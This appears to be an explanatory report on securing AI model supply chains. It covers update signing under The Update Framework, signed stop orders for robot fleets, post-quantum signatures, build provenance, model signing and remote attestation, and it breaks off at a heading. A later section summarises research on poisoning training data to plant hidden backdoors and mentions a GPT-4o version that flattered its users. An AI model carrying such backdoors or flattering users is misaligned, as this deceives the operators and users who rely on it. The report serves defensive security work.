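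The order should also specify which model and versions it covers, which users it affects, and when it starts and ends. An instruction to "suspend Claude", for example, could apply to a chatbot, a programming assistant and a military contractor's system. Precise terms let the company's engineers check the command they are about to send against the order, and give a court something definite to review afterwards. The company must also be able to identify the users an order covers. Precise terms would not have protected Anthropic's American customers in June, because that order already specified whom it barred.

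## What does a signed update guarantee?

A valid signature shows which key was used to sign a file, but not whether the file is the latest version, whether the device has the other files that belong with it, or whether the signer meant it for this device. Developers can close these gaps by signing more than the file itself. But no signature can show that a file is safe. The SolarWinds update that contained a backdoor had a valid signature.

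### What else needs a signature

*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined popular update systems and identified three things a device must be able to verify. The first is the update's content. The second is its timeliness, because an attacker who hides new versions can keep a device on an old one with known weaknesses (a freeze attack). The third is which files the developer offered together. If the device can't verify this, an attacker could combine a new model with an old safety filter that doesn't work with it.

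Most of the systems relied on a single key to protect the content. None used signed files to show that an update was recent.

Two break-ins in August 2008 showed the risk of relying on a single signing key. At Fedora, which publishes a version of Linux, an intruder got into the server that signed its software. The server held the signing key, protected by a passphrase that staff typed in. Fedora sent out a replacement key but authenticated it with the old one, which the intruder might have had. Around the same time, an intruder at the Linux company Red Hat signed several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat believes the key never left its custom hardware, but it had no secure way to make customers' machines reject the files. Samuel and colleagues treat stealing a key and using it in place as equivalent, since a device can't distinguish between them.

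### How The Update Framework divides authority

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. It grew out of Thandy, an updater for the Tor anonymity network. Mathewson (2009), one of Thandy's developers, wrote that an attacker who controlled its download servers could at worst block updates, and that users could detect this. Uptane later adapted TUF for vehicles.

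In TUF, developers sign small files of metadata that describe the updates, and not the updates themselves. Four roles, each with its own keys, sign different files:

| Role | What its file lists | What it mainly prevents | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that count for every role, including root | Continued use of a stolen key | Offline |
| Targets | The length and hash of each approved update | Altered or unapproved files | Offline |
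| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Mixing files from different releases | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Withholding new versions | On a networked server |

Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. A device rejects any file with a lower version number than the one it already holds, so an attacker cannot replay an old version to it.

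The snapshot matters most when several teams approve updates. The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so that one team signs the list of model weights and another signs the list of safety filters. Suppose the current snapshot records version 42 of the weights list and version 17 of the filter list. If an attacker offers version 42 of the weights list with version 16 of the filter list, the device refuses the combination, even though both lists have genuine signatures.

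TUF also supports threshold signing, in which a device accepts a file only if at least *k* of a role's *n* keys have signed it. The device counts each key once, so a thief with one key can't meet a threshold of three by signing three times.

The roles are separate because some keys are much easier to steal than others. The operator needs a new signed timestamp every day or even every hour, so an automated process on a networked server has to sign it. TUF therefore gives the timestamp key very little power. Someone who steals it can hide new updates for a while, but can't approve a file. A thief with enough targets keys can approve malicious files, but if the metadata lists hashes at every level, the thief also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys to get devices to accept those files.

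*Diplomat* (2016), a paper on TUF's system of delegation, used download requests to PyPI, the repository where attackers later published the malicious LiteLLM versions. It estimated that delegation could protect over 99% of users, even if an attacker controlled PyPI unnoticed for a month. But this works only if projects keep their signing keys somewhere safe. LiteLLM's attackers stole publishing passwords from its build system, and could also have stolen a signing key if one had been stored there.

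### One device, three offers

Suppose a delivery robot runs version 41 of its driving model. It has stored snapshot 41, targets file 41 and timestamp 300. The timestamp number is higher because the operator signs a new timestamp every day, and each is valid for one day. On 10 March, after a few days offline, the robot looks for an update. It records the time, checks for a newer root file, finds none and confirms that its current one has not expired.

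An attacker who controls the download server offers the complete set of files for version 40, starting with timestamp 290. Every signature is genuine. The robot verifies the timestamp's signature, then compares the timestamp's number with the 300 it has stored. Because 290 is lower, the robot discards the file, stops the update before downloading the old weights, and reports a possible rollback attack. An attacker who had also stolen the timestamp key could sign a new timestamp, numbered 305, that points to snapshot 40. The robot would refuse that too, because it already holds snapshot 41.

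Next the attacker tries to hide version 42 by offering timestamp 301, which the operator signed on 7 March. The signature is valid and 301 is higher than 300, but the file expired on 8 March, so the robot rejects it and reports a possible freeze attack. The robot can't distinguish between someone withholding updates and a breakdown of the operator's signing server, but the operator should investigate in either case.

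The robot should also check whether the timestamp it already holds has expired. Under the specification, if a server keeps returning timestamp 300, the robot ends each update check without an error, because nothing seems to have changed. But once timestamp 300 has expired, the lack of a newer one is a warning sign.

Finally the robot reaches a server with the correct files for version 42. It makes these checks in order:

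1. Timestamp 304 has a valid signature, a higher number than 300 and an expiry date of 11 March. It points to snapshot 42, which is newer than 41.
2. Snapshot 42 matches the hash and number in the timestamp, has enough valid signatures and has not expired. It lists targets file 42.
3. Targets file 42 matches the snapshot, has enough valid signatures and has not expired.
4. The weights match the length and hash in the targets file. The robot stops downloading if the file exceeds the listed length.

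TUF passes the weights to the rest of the robot's software only after verifying them, and that software still has to check that they suit this model of robot.

The operator can still roll back a faulty version 42 by listing the weights from version 41 again in targets file 43.

These checks depend on the robot's memory and clock. A factory reset may erase the record that the robot once had version 41, so only the expiry dates would protect it from an older release. If its clock has also gone back to an earlier year, it may accept expired files. The operator can reduce both risks by storing the latest version numbers where a reset doesn't erase them and taking the time from a source that the download server doesn't control.

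### Recovering from a stolen key

If someone steals the timestamp key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that replaces it with a new key. Devices check for a new root file at the start of every update, so they stop accepting the stolen key as soon as they receive the new file.

The thief may already have used the key to sign a timestamp with a very high version number. Devices that accepted it would reject every genuine timestamp as too old. To fix this, TUF has devices delete their stored timestamp and snapshot when the root file replaces either role's keys, which lets the numbering start again.

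Replacing root keys requires signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. If the old root file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, at least two old keys and three new ones must sign the new file. A robot that has been in storage for years downloads every root file it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before. Fedora also used an old key to introduce a new one, but anyone who stole that one key could have done the same. A threshold of two would have required the thief to steal a second key.

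An attacker who controls the download server can also withhold the new root file, so devices keep trusting a stolen key until their current root file expires. A short expiry date limits this danger, but the keyholders then have to meet more often to sign a new file. If they forget, every device will stop accepting updates.

If a thief has enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, The Update Framework (TUF) can't repair the damage over the same update channel. TUF advises operators to replace the keys by another route and to assume that attackers have taken over the affected machines. For a robot fleet, this could mean sending a technician to every robot.

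TUF also makes it easier to withdraw a bad update. A conventional signature can stay valid for years after a product is retired, as it did for the X_Trader installer that led to the 3CX breach. In TUF, the developer publishes a new targets file that omits the bad update, and devices that receive the new file no longer accept that update. This doesn't remove the update from devices that have already installed it.

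TUF also doesn't protect the process that produces the update. Samuel and colleagues explicitly assume that the developer's internal processes are secure. TUF could have stopped the attack on Notepad++, but not the one on SolarWinds' build.

### The same checks on a stop command

A signed message containing only the word "stop" would work on every machine that trusts the key, whenever anyone resent it. The signature therefore also has to cover which machines and models the order applies to, when it expires, and a number that prevents reuse.

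Suppose an operator sends order 118 to stop its robots in Lyon, then order 119 to restart them. Someone who recorded order 118 could send it again, but the robots would reject it because they have already accepted 119. An older restart order, number 117, could not undo 118 for the same reason. Robots in Paris trust the same keys but reject both orders because the orders name Lyon.

Expiry works differently for a stop than for an update. If order 118 expires after ten minutes, a robot should refuse it after that. But a robot that has already stopped should stay stopped until it receives a valid order to restart. Otherwise, every stop would end when its order expired. A robot that has no signal for those ten minutes would miss the order, so the operator should keep signing fresh copies for as long as the stop is in force.

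Numbering can also cause a robot to miss an order. Suppose one employee stops a navigation model with order 120 while another stops a speech model with order 121. A robot that receives 121 first would reject 120 as old and leave the navigation model running. It's safer for each new message to list every stop in force, so that a robot needs only the latest one. That message can also keep a robot that has just been switched on from starting.

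An attacker can still block the message. A robot can detect that its latest list or timestamp has expired, but TUF does not specify what the robot should do next. Continuing to run the old version is usually acceptable when an update is late, but could be dangerous when the missing message is an order to stop.

### Flame: a forged Microsoft signature

All these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature. In June 2012, Microsoft explained that Flame, a newly discovered piece of spyware, could pass off its own program as a genuine Windows update, even though its makers had not stolen a Microsoft signing key.

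Flame's makers exploited a Microsoft licensing service that issued certificates to businesses using Windows' remote desktop feature. A certificate is a signed statement of who holds a key and what they may use it for. The service used MD5, an old hash function. In 2004 researchers had shown how to create two different files with the same MD5 hash, which is called a collision. A signature covers only the hash, so a signature on one of these files is also valid for the other. Flame's makers used a collision to transfer Microsoft's signature from a licensing certificate to one they had made. Windows then accepted programs signed with their key as Microsoft's own.

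The weak hash was only part of the problem. Windows traced the licensing certificates back to the same Microsoft authority as the company's own programs, so on versions older than Windows Vista, an attacker could use a licensing certificate to sign a program as Microsoft even without a hash collision.

On 3 June 2012 Microsoft released an update that made Windows reject the licensing authorities involved. Microsoft also stopped the service from issuing certificates that could sign programs, and later limited Windows Update to a certificate reserved for that purpose. TUF's separate roles also restrict what each key can sign, so a device won't accept a list of updates signed with a timestamp key.

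The danger was already public knowledge. Researchers had used MD5 collisions to create a false certificate authority in 2008, and Samuel and colleagues warned in 2010 that rogue certificates threatened update systems. But Microsoft had left MD5 in a licensing service that few people would have considered part of the update channel.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government but have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public.

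The government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement by the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office that the findings pose no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's report that British officials also confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat.

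All of them nevertheless want organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new US standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The two companies had expected to need several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued by Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies, supports the government's call for speed.

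Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether the weaknesses affect signatures, encryption or both. The difference matters for planning. Attackers who break an encryption method can read messages they recorded years ago. A broken signature method lets them forge new approvals, but only on devices that still accept it, so an operator is safe from those forgeries if it moves its whole fleet to another method in time.

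Threshold signing may not help against a broken algorithm. It protects an operator when a thief steals fewer than *k* keys, but an attacker who can forge signatures for one key can probably forge them for every key that uses the same algorithm. If *m* of the keys use the broken algorithm, the threshold protects the fleet only when *k* is greater than *m*. An operator with two old keys and two post-quantum keys would need to require at least three signatures.

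The Update Framework allows such combinations because it lets adopters choose their own signature methods. But a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break all three methods that its specification recommended as of 2024.

### Post-quantum signatures

NIST released its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Two of them, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, are for signatures. NIST had already approved two older methods, LMS and XMSS, for more limited use.

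| Method | Mathematical basis | Status for US national security systems | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | Lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions | Approved for all signing, at its highest strength | Large signatures |
| LMS and XMSS | Hash functions | Approved for software and firmware | The signer must never reuse a one-time key |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | Not approved | Even larger signatures, and slow signing |

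CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's list of algorithms permitted in national security systems. Stern (2026), in an NSA presentation, lists LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware. The NSA's guidance also allows ML-DSA for this. Encryption Consulting points out that SLH-DSA is a valid NIST standard but is not in CNSA 2.0.

Signature size hardly matters for model weights. A signature at ML-DSA's highest strength takes up 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519, a common older method, but both are tiny beside a hundred-gigabyte file. Size matters more for a stop command sent over a slow radio link, where three of these ML-DSA signatures would add almost 14 kilobytes to a message that might otherwise need a few hundred bytes.

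LMS and XMSS need careful record-keeping. Each has a fixed supply of one-time keys, and if the signer uses one key for two different messages, an attacker may be able to forge a signature on a third. A company that restores its signing server from yesterday's backup could therefore accidentally reuse keys it used today. If the operator signed a timestamp every hour, a set of 1,024 keys would run out in less than 43 days, while a set of about a million would last more than a century. These methods suit firmware that needs only a few carefully controlled signatures, but ML-DSA is a better choice for automated timestamps because it doesn't require the signer to track one-time keys.

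New signature methods can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No production system was affected. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) says the result is easy to check, because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and anyone can see whether it recovers the keys. In November, Anthropic published further research on lattices, the basis of ML-DSA. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged this research no threat to cryptography in use and that NIST remains confident in its standards.

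A cautious operator could sign each update with both ML-DSA and a hash-based method and have its devices require both signatures. An attacker would then have to break both methods, which rely on unrelated mathematics.

The official deadlines are still years away. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the NSA's timetable, under which software and firmware signing should prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and use only those by 2030. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports an additional CNSA 2.0 deadline of 1 January for new purchases. For other federal systems, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives NIST's dates as 2031 for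 federal digital signatures and 2035 for the end of the older algorithms. Soghoian reports that NIST has since said it will publish a faster timetable.

### Devices that can't change their key

A device that stores its verification key in ordinary software is fairly easy to switch to a new signature method. The operator sends an update, signed with the old key, that installs a new key and a program to check the new kind of signature. This works only while the old method is secure, because once attackers can forge the old signature, they can send a similar update that installs their own key.

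Many devices also have a key that no update can replace. The manufacturer permanently writes the key, or its hash, into a chip, which uses it to check the first program that runs when the device starts. This hardware root of trust prevents an intruder from substituting another key, but it also prevents the operator. The checking program is often in read-only memory, so the operator can't add ML-DSA to it either.

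NSA (2026) warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and tells operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary. NSA (2024) requires operators of national security systems to upgrade equipment already in use unless they have a waiver.

An operator can still protect part of such a device. If the software that receives updates can be replaced, the new version can require a post-quantum signature on everything that arrives over the network. An attacker with a forged startup program would then need another way to put it on the device, such as opening the case. That risk may be acceptable for a server in a guarded data centre, but less so for a robot left on the street overnight.

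Changing the key is also one of the riskiest updates an operator can send. If the new checking program has a fault, the device may reject every later update, including the repair. Soghoian warns that a rushed move to post-quantum cryptography could take important systems down. The operator should try the change on a few devices, confirm that each can accept an update signed with the new key, and only then remove the old key. Until the old key is removed, an attacker who can forge its signatures can still send updates that the device will accept.

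The NSA advises buyers to make sure new devices have enough memory and processing power for future algorithms. A robot bought in December 2026 and used for ten years would still be running after NIST's current 2035 cut-off, so its buyer needs to ask now which signatures its chip can check.

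## Can anyone prove where a set of weights came from and what is running?

A signature on a weight file shows which key approved it, but not who trained the model, what data they used, or whether a server in a distant data centre has loaded that file. Software developers have tools for both problems, but they work less well for weights, because engineers usually can't repeat a training run exactly and nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights.

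### Build provenance for ordinary software

A program's provenance typically names the version of the source code, the settings, and the build platform, meaning the servers that turned the code into a finished program. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry specification that grades how far a customer can trust this record. SLSA's *Build* track runs from level 0, which has no requirements, to level 3:

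| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the platform built the program | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version | Anyone can forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Changes after the build | An intruder can interfere with the build itself |
| 3 | A platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Changes during the build | The source code is malicious, or an intruder controls the platform |

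Level 3 is aimed at changes like the one at SolarWinds, but it assumes that the build platform is secure, and the attackers had compromised SolarWinds' build platform. Each level also covers only one build, so a program at level 3 can include packages at level 0, and a careful customer has to check each package.

Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025), the current version, added a track for source code. The *Source* levels start with ordinary version control. Level 2 adds a tamper-resistant history of who changed what, level 3 adds rules that the system enforces continuously, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to each change. Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source, so a level 3 build from that source would have left that part out. The attacker would have had to put the whole backdoor in the public source, where reviewers could see it.

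SLSA recommends recording provenance in a format from in-toto, a framework that covers every step of a program's production. The in-toto maintainers explain in a guest post for SLSA (2023) that each attestation identifies a file by its hash and records one kind of fact about it, such as a code review or a test result. Whoever carried out the step signs the attestation. The project's owner signs a separate file, the layout, which lists the required steps and who may perform each one.

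Suppose a company's layout for a safety filter requires a review by Ana or Ben, then a build on one particular server. A customer's computer checks that Ana or Ben signed the review, that the server signed the build record, and that the hash of the reviewed code matches the hash of the code that went into the build. If someone swapped the code in between, the hashes differ and the check fails. A successful check shows that authorised parties signed off on every required step. The result can be trusted only if they recorded the truth, nobody has stolen their keys, and the company required the right steps.

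Many volunteer projects have nowhere safe to keep a signing key. Sigstore, a free service, lets a developer log in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. The developer signs the file and uploads the signature to a public log called Rekor. Anyone checking the file confirms that the certificate names the expected account, that the developer signed while it was valid, and that the log contains the entry. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, this shows that someone who was logged in to that account signed the file at that time, but not that the person owned the account or that the software is any good.

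Rekor only allows additions. Its operator regularly publishes a short fingerprint of the whole log, and independent monitors check that each new fingerprint extends the last, so the operator can't quietly delete or rewrite an entry. A thief who signs with a developer's account leaves a permanent public trace, but the log accepts the thief's entry like any other. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that the log is much less useful if nobody watches for unexpected entries. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* gives such monitoring as the main reason one of the company's AI infrastructure projects moved to the newest version of the log.

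Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust the original build platform. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that Andrew Ayer checked more than 2,672 builds of the Go programming language's tools this way, and every one matched. It's FOSS reports that since 9 May 2026, Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has kept packages out of its testing edition if they fail a reproducibility check.

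A match between the two builds establishes that the program came from the published source, provided the builders are independent. SLSA notes that if both run the same flawed build software, one attack could compromise both. Malicious source code also passes this test, because both builders compile it faithfully.

### Genuine records of malicious builds

On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes tools for web programmers. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance that named the right source repository and build process, because the attackers had run their own code inside that process and used the project's publishing identity.

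Several reports described the provenance as level 3. SLSA (2026) disagrees, because the build platform did not isolate builds from one another or protect the signing credentials. The built-in provenance of npm, the repository that distributed the packages, reaches only level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its highest level, but its level 3 rules do forbid both weaknesses in the build platform. They do not cover the project's own configuration mistake, which first let the attackers in.

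A customer who checked for the expected builder would still have accepted the packages. But both build runs that published them had ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

Three weeks later, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added malicious code to several of the company's projects without review. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 combined weekly downloads. The packages also had valid provenance. Isolating the builds would not have helped, because the code was malicious before the build began. A customer that also demanded evidence of source level 4 should have rejected the packages, since no second person had approved the changes.

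### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. A customer's program later recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The developer can sign through Sigstore, with a company certificate or with a plain key.

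The manifest covers all the files because a model depends on more than its weights. For example, if someone replaced the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes, the model could produce nonsense even though its weights were intact.

A valid signature shows which key signed the files, but not how the developer trained the model. OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, to add details such as training data sources and hardware. But a signature on those details would show only that the developer vouched for them.

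Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NIM, its software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums. Checking the signature is a separate procedure that requires customers to install another tool, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Some customers will probably skip it, which would leave the signature of little use to them, as happened to Notepad++ users.

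The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for companies adopting model signing, using NVIDIA as its example. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping it. When Jiang and colleagues studied Hugging Face in 2023, they found that provenance information there was widely incomplete and seldom signed, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

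RAND recommends checking weights regularly as well as when they arrive. Regular checks could detect that someone altered the file on a server months after the operator installed it.

SLSA and in-toto can also describe a training run. SLSA's rules apply to any file, so a training cluster could sign a record of the code, dataset and starting weights that went into a model. Cesarano and Monperrus object that this only moves the customer's trust from the file to whoever signs the record. The same is true of ordinary software, as the TanStack attack showed. But a suspicious customer can often rebuild a program to check it, which is much harder to do with a model.

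### Why engineers can rarely repeat a training run

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

A GPU, the type of chip that trains most models, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units. The order in which it combines their results can vary between runs, which can change the total. These differences are usually tiny, but they accumulate because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

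*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes several such reruns. Training runs that began from the same model with the same seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) ended with different weights. The researchers also retrained a published model with 150 million parameters. On their measure of distance, the new version was 1.15 from the published one and two reruns of their own were 1.12 apart, so the published model looked like another rerun.

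This result suggests a looser check, which Cesarano and Monperrus call bounded non-determinism. An outsider retrains the model and checks whether the result falls within the normal spread of honest reruns. That could expose a completely different training process, but a small malicious change might fall within the spread.

Developers can also make training exactly repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (2026) calls training deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives that result on different kinds of hardware. The OPEN-1B model is a small language model with a tool that uses ordinary processors or GPUs to audit any step of its initial training. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a larger model, is deterministic from end to end.

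OPEN-1B shows that training can be reproduced, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling it "inherently non-reproducible". *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) more accurately treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem. This does slow the hardware down. Matrix multiplication is most of a language model's computation, and one method of fixing the order of operations, designed for running models, reduces its speed by about 20%.

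For the largest commercial models, secrecy and cost may be bigger obstacles than rounding. To repeat a full training run, an outsider needs the developer's data and code, which most leading companies keep private, and as much computing as the original run took. A company could have independent in-house teams repeat the run, but SLSA says this is likely to be too expensive even for ordinary closed-source programs.

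Checking a sample of training steps takes less computation than repeating them all. The auditor takes the recorded weights from before a step, repeats the step and compares the result with the next recorded weights. If a fraction *f* of the steps were altered, checking *k* random steps has about a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k* chance of finding at least one of them. With 1% of the steps altered, 300 checks give a 95% chance. But if only one step was altered in a run of 69,369, the length of one of the larger runs in the jailbreak research, 300 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it.

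### What else the AI supply chain lacks

Cesarano and Monperrus's study, published in April 2026, covers all the software that surrounds a model, not just the software used in training. The 48 projects in the study declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to the total of 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Only 82.6 million of those lines belong to the projects themselves, so operators get nearly four lines of other code for every line in the projects they chose.

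The count is probably too low, because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for components written in C and C++, or include software such as GPU drivers. The stack is also not a random sample. A language model suggested projects for each role, and the researchers kept those with documented use in production. They identify four properties that AI systems lack:

| Property | What an operator should be able to do | Main obstacle |
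|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Confirm independently that a model is what its developer describes | Outsiders usually can't retrain the model and compare hashes |
| Versioning | Restore an exact earlier combination of model, prompt, filters and other parts | No file records which versions work together |
| Observability | Trace a change in behaviour to the part that changed | Operators don't label answers with the versions that produced them |
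| Traceability | List everything that went into a model and everything derived from it | Companies keep separate and incomplete records |

Poor version tracking could make a rollback go wrong. Many companies adapt a model by training a small add-on called an adapter, which works properly only with the exact weights it was trained on. An operator who restores last month's weights but keeps this month's adapter may get a combination that nobody has tested. Researchers have proposed a single file that fixes the version of every part of the system. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't enforce such a file, because the provider decides which weights to serve.

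In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image generators. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models, which made them hard to trace. A developer that found a backdoor in a popular open model would have the same trouble warning everyone who had built on it.

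Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent a model with several parents, such as one made by merging two others. This seems overstated, because a SLSA record can list any number of inputs. A more serious problem is that SLSA requires only a best effort to list them all, so the record may omit a parent.

One practical proposal is to have outsiders rerun the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and converting the finished weights, and check that the hashes of the results match. The customer then has to take the developer's word only for the training itself.

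### Why correct provenance doesn't show good behaviour

Even an exact rerun of the training can't show that a model is safe. If someone planted harmful examples in the training data, the rerun will reproduce the harmful model bit for bit.

Cesarano and Monperrus summarise several experiments on this risk. Gu and colleagues showed that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation and still respond to inputs an attacker has chosen. Carlini and Terzis found that altering 0.01% of one kind of training data was enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Carlini and others later concluded that an attacker could poison some very large web datasets for about $60. These results show that a dataset can have an accurate record and a correct hash and still be dangerous. They do not show how often such attacks succeed against today's commercial models, whose developers filter their data and train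 in several stages.

A model can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's own staff trained and approved the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, so even a perfect record of where its weights came from would not have revealed the problem.

Operators therefore also test a model before they activate it. Tests can reveal a damaged file, a broad loss of quality or a dangerous behaviour that the testers thought to look for. They are much less reliable for finding rare behaviours, because a sample of requests can miss them, just as a sample of training steps can miss a rare problem in training. An operator would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of triggering a fault that affects one ordinary request in 1,000, and about three million tests for a fault that affects one in a million.

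That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A hidden behaviour may appear only after an input that ordinary users never send, in which case running more ordinary tests barely improves the odds of finding it. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before installing it, but was not satisfied that tests would reveal a deliberate change.

Operators should at least test the file they are going to run. Many quantize a model's weights, which means storing the numbers at lower precision to save memory, and this can measurably change the model's accuracy. Tests on the original weights may therefore miss a fault in the quantized ones. In-toto can help because a signed test result includes the hash of the tested file. A server can then refuse to activate any weights whose hash has no passing result.

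### How a machine can show what it is running

An operator could simply ask each server which model it has loaded. But an intruder who controls the server's software can make it send any answer. Remote attestation gives stronger evidence because it relies on a hardware component that holds a secret key the server's ordinary software can't read. It usually works like this:

1. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and the hardware stores the hashes. These are the machine's measurements, *M*.
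2. The operator sends the machine a new random number, *r*.
3. The hardware signs both with its secret key *ak*, which produces a quote, *q* = Sign(*ak*, (*M*, *r*)).
4. The operator checks the signature, confirms that the quote contains *r*, and compares *M* with the known measurements of the approved software.

The random number prevents replay, because a quote from last week contains a different number. SLSA's draft *Build Env Track Basics* would apply the same technique to the machines that build software. That would give customers some evidence that the build platform is sound, which is the main assumption behind level 3.

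Measurements can confirm which model is running only if they include the weights. The same serving program can load many different models, so its hash doesn't identify the one in use. Hashing a 500-gigabyte file at 2 gigabytes a second takes about four minutes, which is acceptable when a server starts but far too slow for every request.

A customer without access to quotes could instead send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. Exact comparison is unreliable because the same weights, prompt and software can produce different answers on different types of GPU, or when the server processes a different number of requests together. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains this problem and presents software that makes the model's linear layers, a major part of the calculation,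 produce identical results on three generations of GPU. If providers adopted such methods throughout, a mismatch would be much stronger evidence of a different model. Matching answers would still cover only the prompts the customer tried.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When a request is too demanding for an iPhone to handle by itself, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), and Apple uses remote attestation to protect it. Apple publishes the measurements of each PCC software release in a public log that, like Rekor, only allows additions.

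Before sending a request, the phone checks the attested measurements of the available servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone then encrypts the request's key so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple also can't secretly use a special version for one user, because phones would reject any version that isn't in the log.

The log records which software Apple released, but outsiders still have to work out what that software does. Apple publishes the compiled programs for inspection. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple also released source code for selected components, and tools for running a PCC release on a Mac and checking the log's consistency. Researchers have to analyse the remaining components without source code,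 which takes longer and makes them more likely to miss something.

The design also depends on whoever controls the attestation keys. When Apple announced PCC, Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owned these keys, which limits what attestation can guarantee to users. A company that makes the chips, certifies their keys and writes the software could in principle certify a false server.

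Apple's 2026 expansion of PCC to Google's data centres partly addresses this. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for components that could leak users' data, attestation there relies on hardware from at least two independent suppliers. A single dishonest or compromised supplier should therefore not be able to vouch for a false server. Apple also keeps a verifiable list of all the Google hardware in the service. These protections were incomplete at the announcement, and Apple planned to phase them in over a summer preview.

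Attestation hardware has other known limits. The Google servers use confidential computing, in which the processor shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. Apple does not rely on this alone, because someone with privileged access to the machine may bypass it, for instance through side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign false quotes until the people checking them stop accepting that key. A quote can also become out of date, since it may show that a server loaded approved software in the morning but not that an intruder took over the running program in the afternoon.

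### Confirming a replacement or a stop

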